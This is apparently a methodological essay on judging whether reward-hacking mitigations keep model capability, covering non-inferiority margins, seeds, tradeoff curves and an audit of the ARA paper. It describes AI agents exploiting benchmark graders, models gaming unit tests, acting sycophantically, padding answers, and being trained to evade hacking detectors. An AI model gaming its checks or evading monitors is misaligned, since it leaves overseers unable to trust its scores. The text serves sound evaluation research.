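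*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies an agentic benchmark's grader, lists its flaws and writes an exploit using only the information and actions available to a model under test. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. After a second agent patched the flaws, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack examined the patched benchmarks, it often found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

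Three rounds of the cycle reduced the share of hackable tasks to under 10% on the four benchmarks with sounder designs, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld at all. Patching helped much less on benchmarks where the agent and the grader shared an environment, because those needed a redesign. Claude Code served as both attacker and defender, so a different attacker might find exploits that it missed, even in WebArena and OSWorld.

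Akter and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attack by giving models a description of it and training them to keep exploiting the judge without being flagged. Precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and recall from 78.6% to 68.7%. When models tried to evade the whole set of detectors, precision was 78.1% and recall was 74.3%. That set included a judge with a prompt hardened against exploitation, so these results shouldn't be compared with the first baseline. Compared with the closest baseline without an attack, which had a precision of 78.9% and a recall of 79.1%, precision fell by about 1 point and recall by about 5.

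The comparison with adversarial attacks also suggests why a utility metric doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. An attacker can search for any input that fools a deployed classifier, but in a mitigation study only the exploits used in the study's arms matter. A metric with an obscure flaw can therefore still compare the arms correctly. This argument is weaker for capable agents, which can inspect a grader and devise an exploit on the spot, and for models that have trained against a monitor similar to the metric.

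A paper should state how hard the researcher tried to break the metric. A reader can judge a result such as "best-of-64 sampling and 300 steps of training on the metric raised reviewed quality along with the score", but learns little from "we found no exploits". It also helps to inspect a sample of each arm's highest-scoring responses, because an exploit the controls missed is likely to appear there.

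### What the controls cost

Testing the empty policy takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. Testing a damaged model is often easy too, because researchers usually save checkpoints during training and many model families include smaller versions. If every checkpoint scores the same on the metric while a more demanding test shows steady learning, the metric is saturated, and a few evaluation runs are enough to find this out.

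The optimised policy costs more to produce and review. Best-of-16 sampling on 500 problems takes 8,000 responses, and training a model on the metric takes at least one more reinforcement learning run. Human review may well be the largest expense, since reviewing 200 programs before selection and 200 after it takes 100 hours at 15 minutes per program.

The stress test needs ten variants of each response, plus the audits and extra judge calls. Akter and colleagues put this at about 0.8 seconds per response and 2.1% of training time, with about 25 minutes of human spot-checks for a run with ten checkpoints. The initial calibration also needs 100 human-labelled samples.

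A small team can reasonably run the empty and damaged controls on every candidate metric, then run the optimised control only on the metric it intends to use. The optimised control is most needed when the metric is an LLM judge and a similar judge supplied the reward or the penalty. A team can best justify skipping it when neither arm has trained on anything like the metric, as with an exact check on newly generated arithmetic problems.

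## Deciding whether capability was preserved

Even if a metric passes these controls, its scores vary slightly by chance, depending on the tasks chosen and the training run. A researcher has to decide how large a loss would still count as preserved capability, and whether the study is big enough to rule out a larger loss.

### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

Many papers test whether two scores differ significantly and treat a non-significant difference as a sign that the model lost no capability. Suppose the no-loophole arm solves 35 of 100 tasks and the mitigated arm solves 30 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +8 points. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes a loss of 18 points, which is about half the no-loophole arm's score. With only 20 tasks per arm, a real loss would be even less likely to reach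 significance, so small studies can more easily report that capability was preserved.

Medical statisticians faced the same problem when they compared new drugs with established ones. The international guideline on trial statistics in the Federal Register (1998) calls it "inappropriate" to infer non-inferiority from a non-significant test.

The sample sizes in AI research make this mistake easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that removing shortcuts from AI agents' environments cut exploits by 5.7 points "without degrading task success". The study usually tests each model on 40 task instances. If a model succeeds on about 80% of them with and without the change, the confidence interval for the difference is roughly ±18 points. Pooling 13 models would narrow it to about ±5 points if all the instances were independent.

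Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited similar claims about compression, which shrinks a model to save memory. None of the 16 claims of "negligible" or no degradation came with a threshold for negligible loss stated in advance. In about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected between compressed models and their originals, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out a 2-point difference.

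### The non-inferiority test

In a non-inferiority test, the researcher must show that the loss of utility is small. Before seeing the results, the researcher fixes a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss at which capability would still count as preserved. D is the mitigated arm's utility minus the no-loophole arm's. The mitigation passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies above −m. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same rule to drugs. A treatment whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

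With a margin of 3 points, the possible results include these:

| 95% interval for D | Significant difference? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +2.0 | No | Preserved within the margin |
| −6.0 to +4.0 | No | Undecided |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | A real loss, but within the margin |
| −5.0 to −1.0 | Yes | A real loss that may exceed the margin |
| −8.0 to −4.0 | Yes | A loss larger than the margin |

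Results like the third row's do occur, though they may look contradictory. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's margin of 10. A paper with a result like this should report both the drop in score and that it fell within the margin.

Careless measurement helps a treatment pass a non-inferiority trial because it blurs the difference between the arms. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns about sloppiness for this reason. It also requires evidence that a trial had assay sensitivity, meaning that it could have detected a difference. The damaged-model control provides that evidence for a utility metric.

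A blunt metric understates losses, so it needs a stricter margin. If a − f is 0.6 in both arms, a true loss of 3 points measures as 1.8 points, and ruling it out takes a margin of 1.8 points and about 2.8 times as many tasks.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect how much loss the model's users could accept, but it also has an upper limit. The FDA illustrates this limit with reteplase, a heart-attack drug tested against an older one, streptokinase. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. A drug no better than placebo could have passed with a margin above 2.1 points. The regulator wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

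In a mitigation study, the benefit at risk is what the model learns from training, measured as the gap between the before-training and no-loophole arms. Suppose this gap is 12 points, with a lower confidence limit of 9. A margin above 9 could pass a model that had learned nothing, while a margin of 3 requires the model to keep at least two thirds of the smallest plausible gain. AI researchers can test the model from before training, whereas drug trials often have to estimate the placebo comparison from old studies because withholding treatment would be unethical.

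A margin in points also needs to be compared with the score itself. Three points is about 9% of a 35% solve rate, but Wu and Tang's Llama model solved only 6.8% of LeetCode problems in the no-loophole arm. With a 3-point margin, that model could lose 44% of its successes and still count as having preserved its capability.

A large drop in hacking is not a good reason to widen the margin. The FDA allows a larger margin if the new drug has shown some other important advantage. The European Medicines Agency draft rejects wider margins based on advantages that a sponsor merely expects, though it accepts that a proven advantage can outweigh a modest loss in the final decision. The European approach suits mitigation studies better because setting the margin on utility alone lets readers weigh the reduction in hacking themselves and avoids counting that benefit twice.

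*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the margin to a practical requirement or a known noise floor. The practical requirement is safer because a margin based on noise grows as the measurements get worse. The European Medicines Agency also warns against picking a margin just because a feasible study could meet it.

Medicine has no standard non-inferiority margin that these evaluations could adopt. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that trials often gave no reason for their margin. Among trials that aimed to preserve a fraction of the older drug's effect, that fraction ranged from 0 to 85%, with a median of 50%.

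### How many tasks

Suppose both arms truly solve a share p of the tasks, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of passing when the mitigation costs nothing. With a one-sided error of 2.5%, the number of independent tasks per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / m².

For p = 0.35 and m = 0.03, this is (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.35 · 0.65 / 0.03², or about 3,970. Because the margin is squared, a 1-point margin needs nine times as many tasks. The calculation assumes that the mitigation causes no true loss. If it actually lowers the score by 1 point, only 2 points of the margin remain, and the same chance of passing requires about 2.25 times as many tasks.

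Few benchmarks are that large, but giving both arms the same tasks reduces the number considerably. Tasks that both arms solve or both fail then contribute nothing to the difference. If d is the share of tasks that exactly one arm solves, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / m².

If the arms' successes were unrelated, d would be 0.455 and the comparison would again need 3,970 tasks. It needs about 1,740 at d = 0.20 and about 1,050 at d = 0.12, the median disagreement between Singh's compressed models and their originals. Two arms trained in separate reinforcement learning runs probably disagree more often, so researchers should measure d in a pilot. A 500-task benchmark with d = 0.20 can support a margin of about 5.6 points, not 3.

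Repeated attempts at each task also help detect smaller differences in score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, in which going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The researcher should average the answers to each question first, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent tasks.

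Related tasks cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 projects, so its effective sample size may also be much smaller than 500.

When a study cannot establish equivalence, Singh suggests adding tasks, widening the margin and stating it, or reporting the interval without claiming equivalence. Widening the margin is defensible only if the larger loss of capability would also be acceptable in use.

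### How many training runs

Testing on more tasks lets a study compare two particular trained models more precisely. But a claim about a mitigation also has to hold for models trained with other seeds, and testing one pair of models on more tasks doesn't show whether it does.

Assume that a model's score varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten seeds per arm, as in Wong and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms is

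±2.10 · 2 · √(2/10) ≈ ±1.9 points,

where 2.10 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for two groups of ten. With a 3-point margin, an observed loss of up to about 1.1 points can still pass. With three seeds the multiplier rises to 2.78 and the interval to about ±4.5, so only an observed gain above about 1.5 points passes. A mitigation that truly costs nothing would pass about nine times in ten with ten seeds, but only about three times in ten with three.

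The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation:

| Seeds per arm | SD of 1 point | SD of 2 points | SD of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.3 | ±4.5 | ±11.3 |
| 10 | ±0.9 | ±1.9 | ±4.7 |
| 20 | ±0.6 | ±1.3 | ±3.2 |

Published values cover this whole range. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 point over three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents trained a small model, most values were between 1 and 3 points, but the largest was 6.9. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured about 5 points and calculated that detecting a 3-point gain would take 44 seeds per arm. Ruling out a 3-point loss would also take 44 seeds per arm if the arms are truly equal.

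Two points is therefore reasonable only as a planning value. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. An observed value of 1.0 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6. Reward hacking may add variation, because models find a loophole in some runs but not others.

The variation that matters is between separate runs, not between checkpoints of one run, as *What Broke & Why* stresses. A single run can be badly misleading. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and found that changing only the seed moved its accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training recipe it tested.

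Using the same seeds in both arms sometimes narrows the interval around the measured difference. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods on three shared seeds and found gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in a small model. Analysing these as pairs gives an interval of about ±0.4 points, compared with ±1.2 for separate groups. Averaging the scores over six benchmarks and 32 attempts per problem also kept the variation low. Pairing may help less once one arm starts to hack, because runs that began alike can diverge. The researcher should choose the seeds and the method of analysis beforehand, as in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which fixed 30 shared seeds before any run started.

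### Comparing methods at equal hack rates

Most mitigations have an adjustable strength, such as the size of a penalty. When Khalifa and colleagues increased the strength of theirs, one model's hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a LeetCode dataset. Plotting utility against hack rate at several strengths gives the mitigation's tradeoff curve.

A single point from each method rarely settles which is better, because one method may simply have run at a gentler setting. Equal penalty strengths don't make the comparison fair either, since two monitors can score the same behaviour on different scales. It is better to compare utility at the same hack rate. Here are invented results for two methods:

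| Strength | Method A: hack rate | Method A: utility | Method B: hack rate | Method B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| Medium | 20% | 29% | 15% | 28% |
| Strong | 8% | 27% | 5% | 23% |

Linear interpolation between neighbouring points gives a utility of about 27.3% for A and 25.5% for B at a 10% hack rate. At a 30% hack rate, A has a utility of 29.5% and B has 30.3%. Method A is better for someone who needs a low hack rate, and B for someone who can tolerate a higher one.

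One setting dominates another if its hack rate is no higher, its utility is no lower, and it is strictly better on at least one. A method dominates a rival if each of the rival's settings is dominated by at least one of the method's settings. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier. Because measurements of hack rate and utility are noisy, a claim of dominance needs a non-inferiority test on each and a clear improvement on at least one.

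*hacktrace* (2026) shows why the whole curve matters. It compares its own monitor with a rival, using each monitor's scores as penalties while a model learns to program. After long training at one penalty strength, the paper's monitor gave 0% cheating and 21.3% honest passes, while the rival gave 50.9% and 12.5%. At half that strength, the paper's monitor did worse than the rival. That matters little if developers can choose the higher strength. To do as well, the rival would need some setting that matched 0% cheating and 21.3% honest passes.

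Very different sets of runs can also have the same average hack rate. A rate of 10% may mean that every model hacks on a tenth of the tasks, or that one training run in ten produces a model that hacks almost constantly. In the second case, a point on the line between two settings may not correspond to any model that anyone could train. Plotting each run separately shows which case applies.

### Why a single weighted score hides the tradeoff

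Some researchers combine utility and hack rate into one score, such as utility minus w times the hack rate, where w sets how much utility is worth giving up for a given reduction in hacking. With w = 1, a model that solves 30% of tasks and hacks on 40% scores −10, which is lower than the zero scored by a model that returns only blank files.

Akter and colleagues plot the reduction in hacking against the loss of performance, which is more informative, but then call one point the best available tradeoff. Their combined mitigation cut hacking by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%. Reward rebalancing, one of the simpler techniques, cut hacking by 32.4% and performance by 3.2%, so neither method is better on both measures. Compared with rebalancing, the combined method removes another 22.2 points of hacking and loses another 5.9 points of performance, a ratio of about 3.8 to 1. A developer of a coding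 agent that runs unsupervised might accept that tradeoff, but the maker of a writing assistant might not.

If a weighted score is unavoidable, for instance to choose a checkpoint automatically, the paper should state the weight and show whether the ranking changes under other plausible weights. It should also report the two results separately.

### When utility metrics disagree

Apparent conflicts between metrics can be mostly noise. In a hypothetical example, Miller compares two models and finds that the first differs from the second by +2.5 points on MATH (paired interval +1.2 to +3.8), −3.1 on HumanEval (−7.2 to +1.0) and −2.7 on MGSM, a multilingual maths test (−6.1 to +0.7). Only the MATH interval excludes zero, so Miller concludes that the other two differences are indistinguishable from noise. But if preserving capability means losing no more than 3 points, the first model passes on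 MATH and is undecided on the other two benchmarks, where the intervals extend below −3. More data is needed on those benchmarks before the possible losses can be dismissed.

The researcher should decide beforehand which metric is primary and what the others are for. To claim that a mitigation preserved coding, factual knowledge and writing, the researcher has to set a margin for each and show that all three pass. This requirement doesn't raise the risk of a false claim, but it makes a true one harder to establish, since three independent tests with 80% power would all pass only about half the time. If one pass out of three would be enough for the claim, the researcher has to correct for multiple comparisons. Averaging the metrics is a poor solution because a gain in writing can hide a loss in coding.

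When two metrics for the same ability clearly disagree, the next step is to find out why. The cause may be the scoring. When Singh changed the rule for extracting answers from one model's responses to grade-school maths problems, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the responses were identical. Comparing response lengths, rerunning programs on new tests and correcting a judge's errors with human labels can often show which metric is at fault. Until the cause is found, the result is unresolved. Dropping the unfavourable metric is justified only if the checks reveal a fault that would have disqualified it even if its result had been favourable.

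### The case against strict margins

Strict margins suit regulators, who must approve or reject a drug. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, argue that other research should focus on the estimate and its interval. They describe two similar HIV trials that compared raltegravir with an older drug class. The share of patients who did well was 1.8 points higher with raltegravir in one trial (interval −4.7 to +8.3) and 4.2 points higher in the other (−2.4 to +10.7). The intervals were similar, but the trials reached different conclusions. The first had a 12-point margin and concluded that raltegravir was an acceptable alternative. The second was designed to show that raltegravir was better, failed to do so, and concluded that there was no advantage in switching.

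Their argument applies well to exploratory work on mitigations. A researcher who tries 20 steering vectors on 60 tasks each can't meet a sensible margin, and requiring one might lead them to set a wide margin or drop a useful pilot. Reporting the loss and its interval is enough, as long as the paper doesn't claim that capability was preserved. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) offers another option, which is to report the tightest margin that the data support. If the interval for D runs from −4.2 to +1.0, the study can rule out losses larger than 4.2 points, and readers can decide whether that is good enough.

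A margin chosen after seeing the results can still be informative if the paper labels it as such. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' activations, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory because the researchers had already seen the main results.

The stricter approach is needed for claims that a mitigation is ready to use, and it is feasible in machine learning. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which audits models that make decisions, preregistered a 2-point margin for one accuracy comparison and used the same margin for all later ones. A team can explore freely on one set of tasks and seeds, then fix the method, metric and margin before running the final comparison on new tasks and seeds.

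## Auditing a published tradeoff claim

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) is a mitigation that Beigi and colleagues published in 2026. They report that it has the best alignment-utility tradeoff of the methods they compared, on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), padded answers and gamed unit tests. In each case, the model hacks less than after ordinary reinforcement learning and also gets a higher utility score. The published numbers support the drop in hacking much better than the gain in utility.

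### How the method works

ARA first trains two networks against each other. The hacker is a language model that learns, through the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, to write responses that score highly with the reward model and also look genuine to the auditor. The auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes the reward model's internal state for a response as input and outputs its confidence A, between 0 and 1, that the response is genuine. The hacker maximises

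R + λ · log A

where R is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. The hacker trains for five updates for every one of the auditor's.

The second stage trains the model that people would use. Its reward is R · A^γ, with γ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for code. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, the auditor's confidence averaged 0.82 on genuine responses and 0.19 on exploits. With γ = 2, a response at 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward and one at 0.19 keeps less than 4%, so exploiting the reward model is no longer an advantage.

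The researchers also trained the hacker on R · A^γ. The share of its outputs that were verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because good answers also earn a high reward under that formula and the hacker began writing more of them.

### The main results and the missing arm

These are the length and code results for Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised model has learned from example responses but has had no reinforcement learning.

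| Model | Average length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Gaming rate | Pass@1 on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 142 | 22.8 | about 4% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| ARA | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

An earlier version of the paper used Llama-2-7B and found the same pattern. ARA beat PPO by 1.0 points on ROUGE-L and 1.6 on pass@1 in that version, compared with 0.9 and 1.3 in the later one. Similar results on two base models make a fluke less likely, though any flaw in the metrics would affect both.

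The supervised model is the before-training arm and PPO is the unmitigated arm, but the table lacks a no-loophole arm. For code, this could be a model trained with PPO on tests that it can't see or edit. If such a model solved 45% of the problems, ARA would have recovered only a small part of the performance lost to hacking, but if it solved 38%, ARA would have recovered all of it.

The sycophancy results look better for ARA. In the earlier version, PPO raised helpfulness from 41.3 to 76.8 but doubled the sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 72.4%. All five rival mitigations reduced sycophancy but lost more than 8 points of helpfulness compared with PPO. ARA reduced sycophancy to 38.4% and scored 77.2 on helpfulness. A judge biased toward agreeable answers would inflate PPO's score more than ARA's, so that bias can't explain the result. A bias toward long answers might, since it could raise both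 scores above the supervised model's. The table doesn't give lengths for these answers.

Comparing the text with the tables reveals some smaller errors. According to the earlier version, a hacker trained on all three kinds of hacking hacks more than one trained on any single kind. Its table shows this only for length (78.1% against 52.3%). For sycophancy and code, the combined hacker scored slightly below the hacker trained on that kind alone.

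### How much of the ROUGE-L gain could come from length

Beigi and colleagues don't name the ROUGE-L variant, and the meaning of the 0.9-point gain depends on it. Suppose first that it is F1. Solving the F1 formula for the longest common subsequence (LCS) gives the number of tokens that a typical answer shares with the reference, in order:

| Model | LCS if the reference has 100 tokens | LCS if the reference has 300 tokens |
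|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28 | 50 |
| PPO | 53 | 77 |
| ARA | 32 | 57 |

This calculation treats the averages as if they described one typical answer, so the numbers are approximate. On either assumption, PPO's answer matches about 20 more tokens than ARA's and has a lower F1 only because it is 184 tokens longer. About 11% of those extra tokens match the reference, and about 12% would have to match to keep F1 from falling. Deleting the extra tokens from PPO's answers would produce the whole 0.9-point gain while leaving the remaining text unchanged.

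The variant is more likely F1 than recall, because recall fits the other rows badly. PPO's answers are 2.4 times as long as the supervised model's, yet they score only 1.3 points higher. On recall, that would mean about four more matching tokens out of 199 for a 300-token reference, and common words such as "the" would probably add more matches than that. If the variant is recall after all, the gain is much more impressive, because longer answers normally score higher on recall.

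The name "ROUGE-L" is also ambiguous because it covers two ways of finding matches. *OrderSum* (2025) distinguishes a version that compares texts sentence by sentence from one that treats each text as a single sequence. The first ignores the order of sentences across the summary, so the two can score the same answer differently. The common pyrouge package computes only the sentence-by-sentence version, while Google's rouge-score package offers both.

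In earlier work on summarisation, changing length alone moved ROUGE scores by much more than 0.9 points. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) scored randomly chosen sentences from news articles. ROUGE-1 F1 rose by 5 points, from 24.5 at 43 words to 29.6 at 85 words. None of the four systems tested scored better beyond 100 words than it had with shorter summaries. In headline generation, *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) found that keeping about the first 18 words of a sentence instead of the first 8 raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points. The tasks and the ROUGE score differ from those behind the 0.9-point figure, so the comparison is only rough.

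Sun and colleagues propose dividing a system's score by that of random sentences of the same total length. In their data, the first three sentences of an article beat one neural summariser by 40.1 to 39.2 on raw F1 but lost by 1.35 to 1.40 after this correction. ARA's score is 3.7% higher than PPO's in relative terms, so the same correction would remove ARA's lead if random text of 157 tokens outscored random text of 341 tokens by more than 3.7%.

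The right length also depends on the references. News references in the widely used CNN/DailyMail set average only 55 words, according to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). If the references here were that short, PPO's answers of roughly 250 words would have to contain about two thirds of the reference's words to reach an F1 of 24.1. That is possible for text copied from an article but high for a model writing in its own words, so the references were probably longer. Beigi and colleagues cite *ODIN* as the template for this experiment, but *ODIN* used neither ROUGE nor reference texts. It also compared methods at equal length, which isn't possible with the ARA table because it has only one length and one score for each method.

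Length is a much weaker explanation for ARA's lead over the supervised model. ARA's answers are only 15 tokens longer but score 2.2 points higher. Under F1, they match 4 to 7 more tokens of the reference, far more than 15 tokens of padding would probably add. The ROUGE-L results are therefore reasonable evidence that ARA's answers are better than the supervised model's, but almost no evidence that they are better than PPO's.

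### Why the code results don't fit together

PPO gamed the tests in 56.9% of its solutions and passed the held-out tests in 37.1%. If gamed solutions always fail the held-out tests, then every pass came from the other 43.1%, and 86% of those solutions passed. The same calculation gives 33% for the supervised model and 47% for ARA. It would be very surprising if learning to game the tests had made PPO's non-gamed solutions so much better.

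The earlier version has the same puzzle and includes the rival methods, such as *ODIN*, InfoRM (which filters irrelevant features out of the reward model) and a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.

| Method (Llama-2-7B) | Gaming rate | Pass@1 | Implied success rate of other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 4.2% | 28.5% | 30% |
| ARA | 19.6% | 35.8% | 45% |
| InfoRM | 39.8% | 33.1% | 55% |
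| *ODIN* | 42.1% | 33.5% | 58% |
| Reward model ensemble | 44.3% | 34.0% | 61% |
| Filtering out unusually high rewards | 46.7% | 32.4% | 61% |
| PPO with a stronger KL penalty | 48.5% | 31.8% | 62% |
| PPO | 61.3% | 34.2% | 88% |

The implied success rate rises almost in step with the gaming rate, while pass@1 barely changes among the models trained with reinforcement learning. The table can't show why, but there are several possible explanations.

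#### Gamed solutions that pass

Some gamed solutions may pass the held-out tests. About 30% of PPO's gamed solutions would have to pass if its other solutions were as good as ARA's, or 40% if they were only as good as the supervised model's.

Other studies provide evidence against this for hardcoded answers. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 inspected solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning contained a hack, mostly memorised sample outputs. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general algorithm. Gabor and colleagues likewise found no hack that passed all the held-out tests of an unambiguous problem, apart from the three heuristic programs.

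Unlike hardcoding, tampering with the tests can accompany a correct program, as it usually did in Gomez's experiments. Beigi and colleagues count both as gaming. If PPO mostly tampered, its gaming rate and pass@1 could both be right, but some of the gaming that ARA prevented would have been tampering that accompanied correct programs.

#### Gaming only the hard problems

PPO may have gamed only the problems that it couldn't solve. *X-Coder* shows that this can happen to some extent. Of its model's solutions without a hack, 88% passed, and hacks made up 44% of its failures. PPO would have to be far more selective, with gaming responsible for 90% of its failures and none of its successes. Models usually don't hack so selectively once they have found a loophole. In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini went on to hack nearly everything.

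#### Rates measured under different conditions

The gaming rate may have a different denominator. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from Countdown to ordinary coding tasks, they calculated the hack rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, reasoning that a solution that fails them hasn't exploited anything. If PPO's 56.9% was calculated this way, and solutions that pass the held-out tests also pass the visible ones, then at least 73% of the solutions that don't game the tests must be correct. That is less extreme than 86% but still hard to believe. This reading also conflicts with the earlier version's definition of gaming rate as a fraction of solutions.

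The two rates may also come from different prompts or different points in training. Beigi and colleagues write that true performance, which for code is pass@1 on held-out tests, peaked early under PPO and then declined. If pass@1 came from a checkpoint near the peak and the gaming rate from the end of training, the two rates would not conflict. PPO's final ability would then be lower than the table's figure, and ARA's real advantage would be larger than 1.3 points.

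All of these explanations are inferred from averages. A breakdown of each model's solutions would show which is right. Wong and colleagues, for example, sort solutions into five groups, including one for correct code that also overwrites the tests.

### The judges behind the labels

GPT-4 classifies which solutions count as gaming, and the closely related GPT-4o provides the win rates, so the two measurements may share blind spots. In the paper's test of GPT-4 as a detector, it rated 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high reward model scores, on a scale from 0 (likely an exploit) to 1 (likely genuine). The genuine responses averaged 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, compared with 0.91 and 0.89 from the reward model. GPT-4 therefore separated the two groups much better than the reward model did, but far from perfectly.

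GPT-4 must label ordinary code more accurately, or use a stricter threshold, than these averages suggest. If the averages were its error rates on the code labels, it would wrongly flag 22% of genuine responses and miss 34% of exploits. Even a model that never gamed would then have a measured gaming rate of 22%, but ARA and the supervised model are both below that.

Detection errors are also unlikely to account for the whole drop in gaming. If ARA really gamed as often as PPO, GPT-4 would have to miss 68% of ARA's exploits and none of PPO's. A smaller bias is plausible, because ARA's reward favours whatever the auditor accepts, and solutions that fool the auditor may also fool GPT-4. If the researchers used GPT-4 to help identify the exploits for training the auditor, the auditor may have learned to overlook the same exploits that GPT-4 overlooks in the evaluation.

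### Tuning and chance

The reward that trains ARA's final model includes neither ROUGE-L nor held-out test results, so the model can't have trained on these metrics directly. However, the metrics seem to have influenced the choice of settings. The main experiments use the values of γ at which utility peaked in the paper's sweep. The appendix also varies seven other settings one at a time, and its default row exactly matches the headline results, so the researchers appear to have compared settings on the same evaluation that produced the main table.

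These extra results are very useful to an auditor, because they show which of ARA's advantages depend on the settings:

| Measure | PPO | ARA, default settings | ARA, average of 21 alternatives | ARA, range of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 341 | 157 | 165 | 151–190 |
| Gaming rate | 56.9% | 18.4% | 21.3% | 17.5–29.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 24.1 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.9–25.1 |
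| Pass@1 | 37.1% | 38.4% | 37.5% | 35.8–38.6% |

Every alternative setting gamed far less than PPO and wrote far shorter answers. The gain in pass@1 depends more on the settings. The alternatives gained 0.4 points over PPO on average, compared with 1.3 for the default, and five of the 21 scored below PPO. Some of the alternatives are deliberately poor settings, so their average understates what a sensible user would get. The researchers didn't simply report the highest utility they found, since training the hacker for seven updates per auditor update, instead of the default five, gave slightly higher ROUGE-L and pass@1.

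The paper lists training settings only for ARA's own components, so readers can't tell whether the rival methods were tuned to a comparable degree. This matters for a claim that ARA is the best of the group.

Each result is an average over three training seeds. According to its text, the earlier version reports 95% confidence intervals, but its main table gives only the averages. With three seeds per arm, a 1.3-point gain in pass@1 is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.6 points, and a 0.9-point gain in ROUGE-L only if it is below about 0.4. Most published standard deviations for other reinforcement learning runs are above these limits.

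The weaker claim that ARA's pass@1 isn't much lower than PPO's is easier to support. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for the change in pass@1 runs from −1.0 to +3.6, which would meet a 3-point non-inferiority margin. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it runs from −3.2 to +5.8 and narrowly misses that margin. These intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which depends on the size of the test set. The earlier version has a question mark where the citation for its code test data should be.

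### Which conclusions hold up

Unlike many mitigation studies, the paper tests several base models and five rival methods, measures utility in more than one way, and scores code on tests not used in training. Its ablations are detailed enough for readers to find weaknesses they would have missed in a shorter paper.

| Claim | Assessment | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ARA games tests much less often than PPO | Well supported, though the exact size depends on GPT-4's labels | Human labels for a random sample of each model's solutions |
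| ARA writes much shorter answers than PPO | Established by counting tokens | None needed |
| ARA's summaries are better than PPO's | Not shown, since length could explain the whole gain | Precision, recall and human preferences at equal length |
| ARA programs better than PPO | Unresolved | Gaming and correctness for each solution, from one checkpoint and prompt |
| ARA is less sycophantic without being less helpful | Promising | Answer lengths, and helpfulness ratings from a judge unrelated to GPT-4 |
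| ARA preserves what training would have taught without a loophole | Untested | A no-loophole arm |
| ARA has the best tradeoff of the methods compared | Likely for hacking, uncertain for utility | Several settings of each rival, compared at equal hack rates |

Most of these measurements need no new training. If Beigi and colleagues kept the models' outputs, they could cross-tabulate gaming with correctness, name the ROUGE-L variant, and report precision, recall and the results for each seed in an afternoon. The human labels would take longer. The no-loophole arm needs the most compute, with three more training runs for each task and base model. For code, it would probably change how the results are interpreted more than any other measurement in the table.
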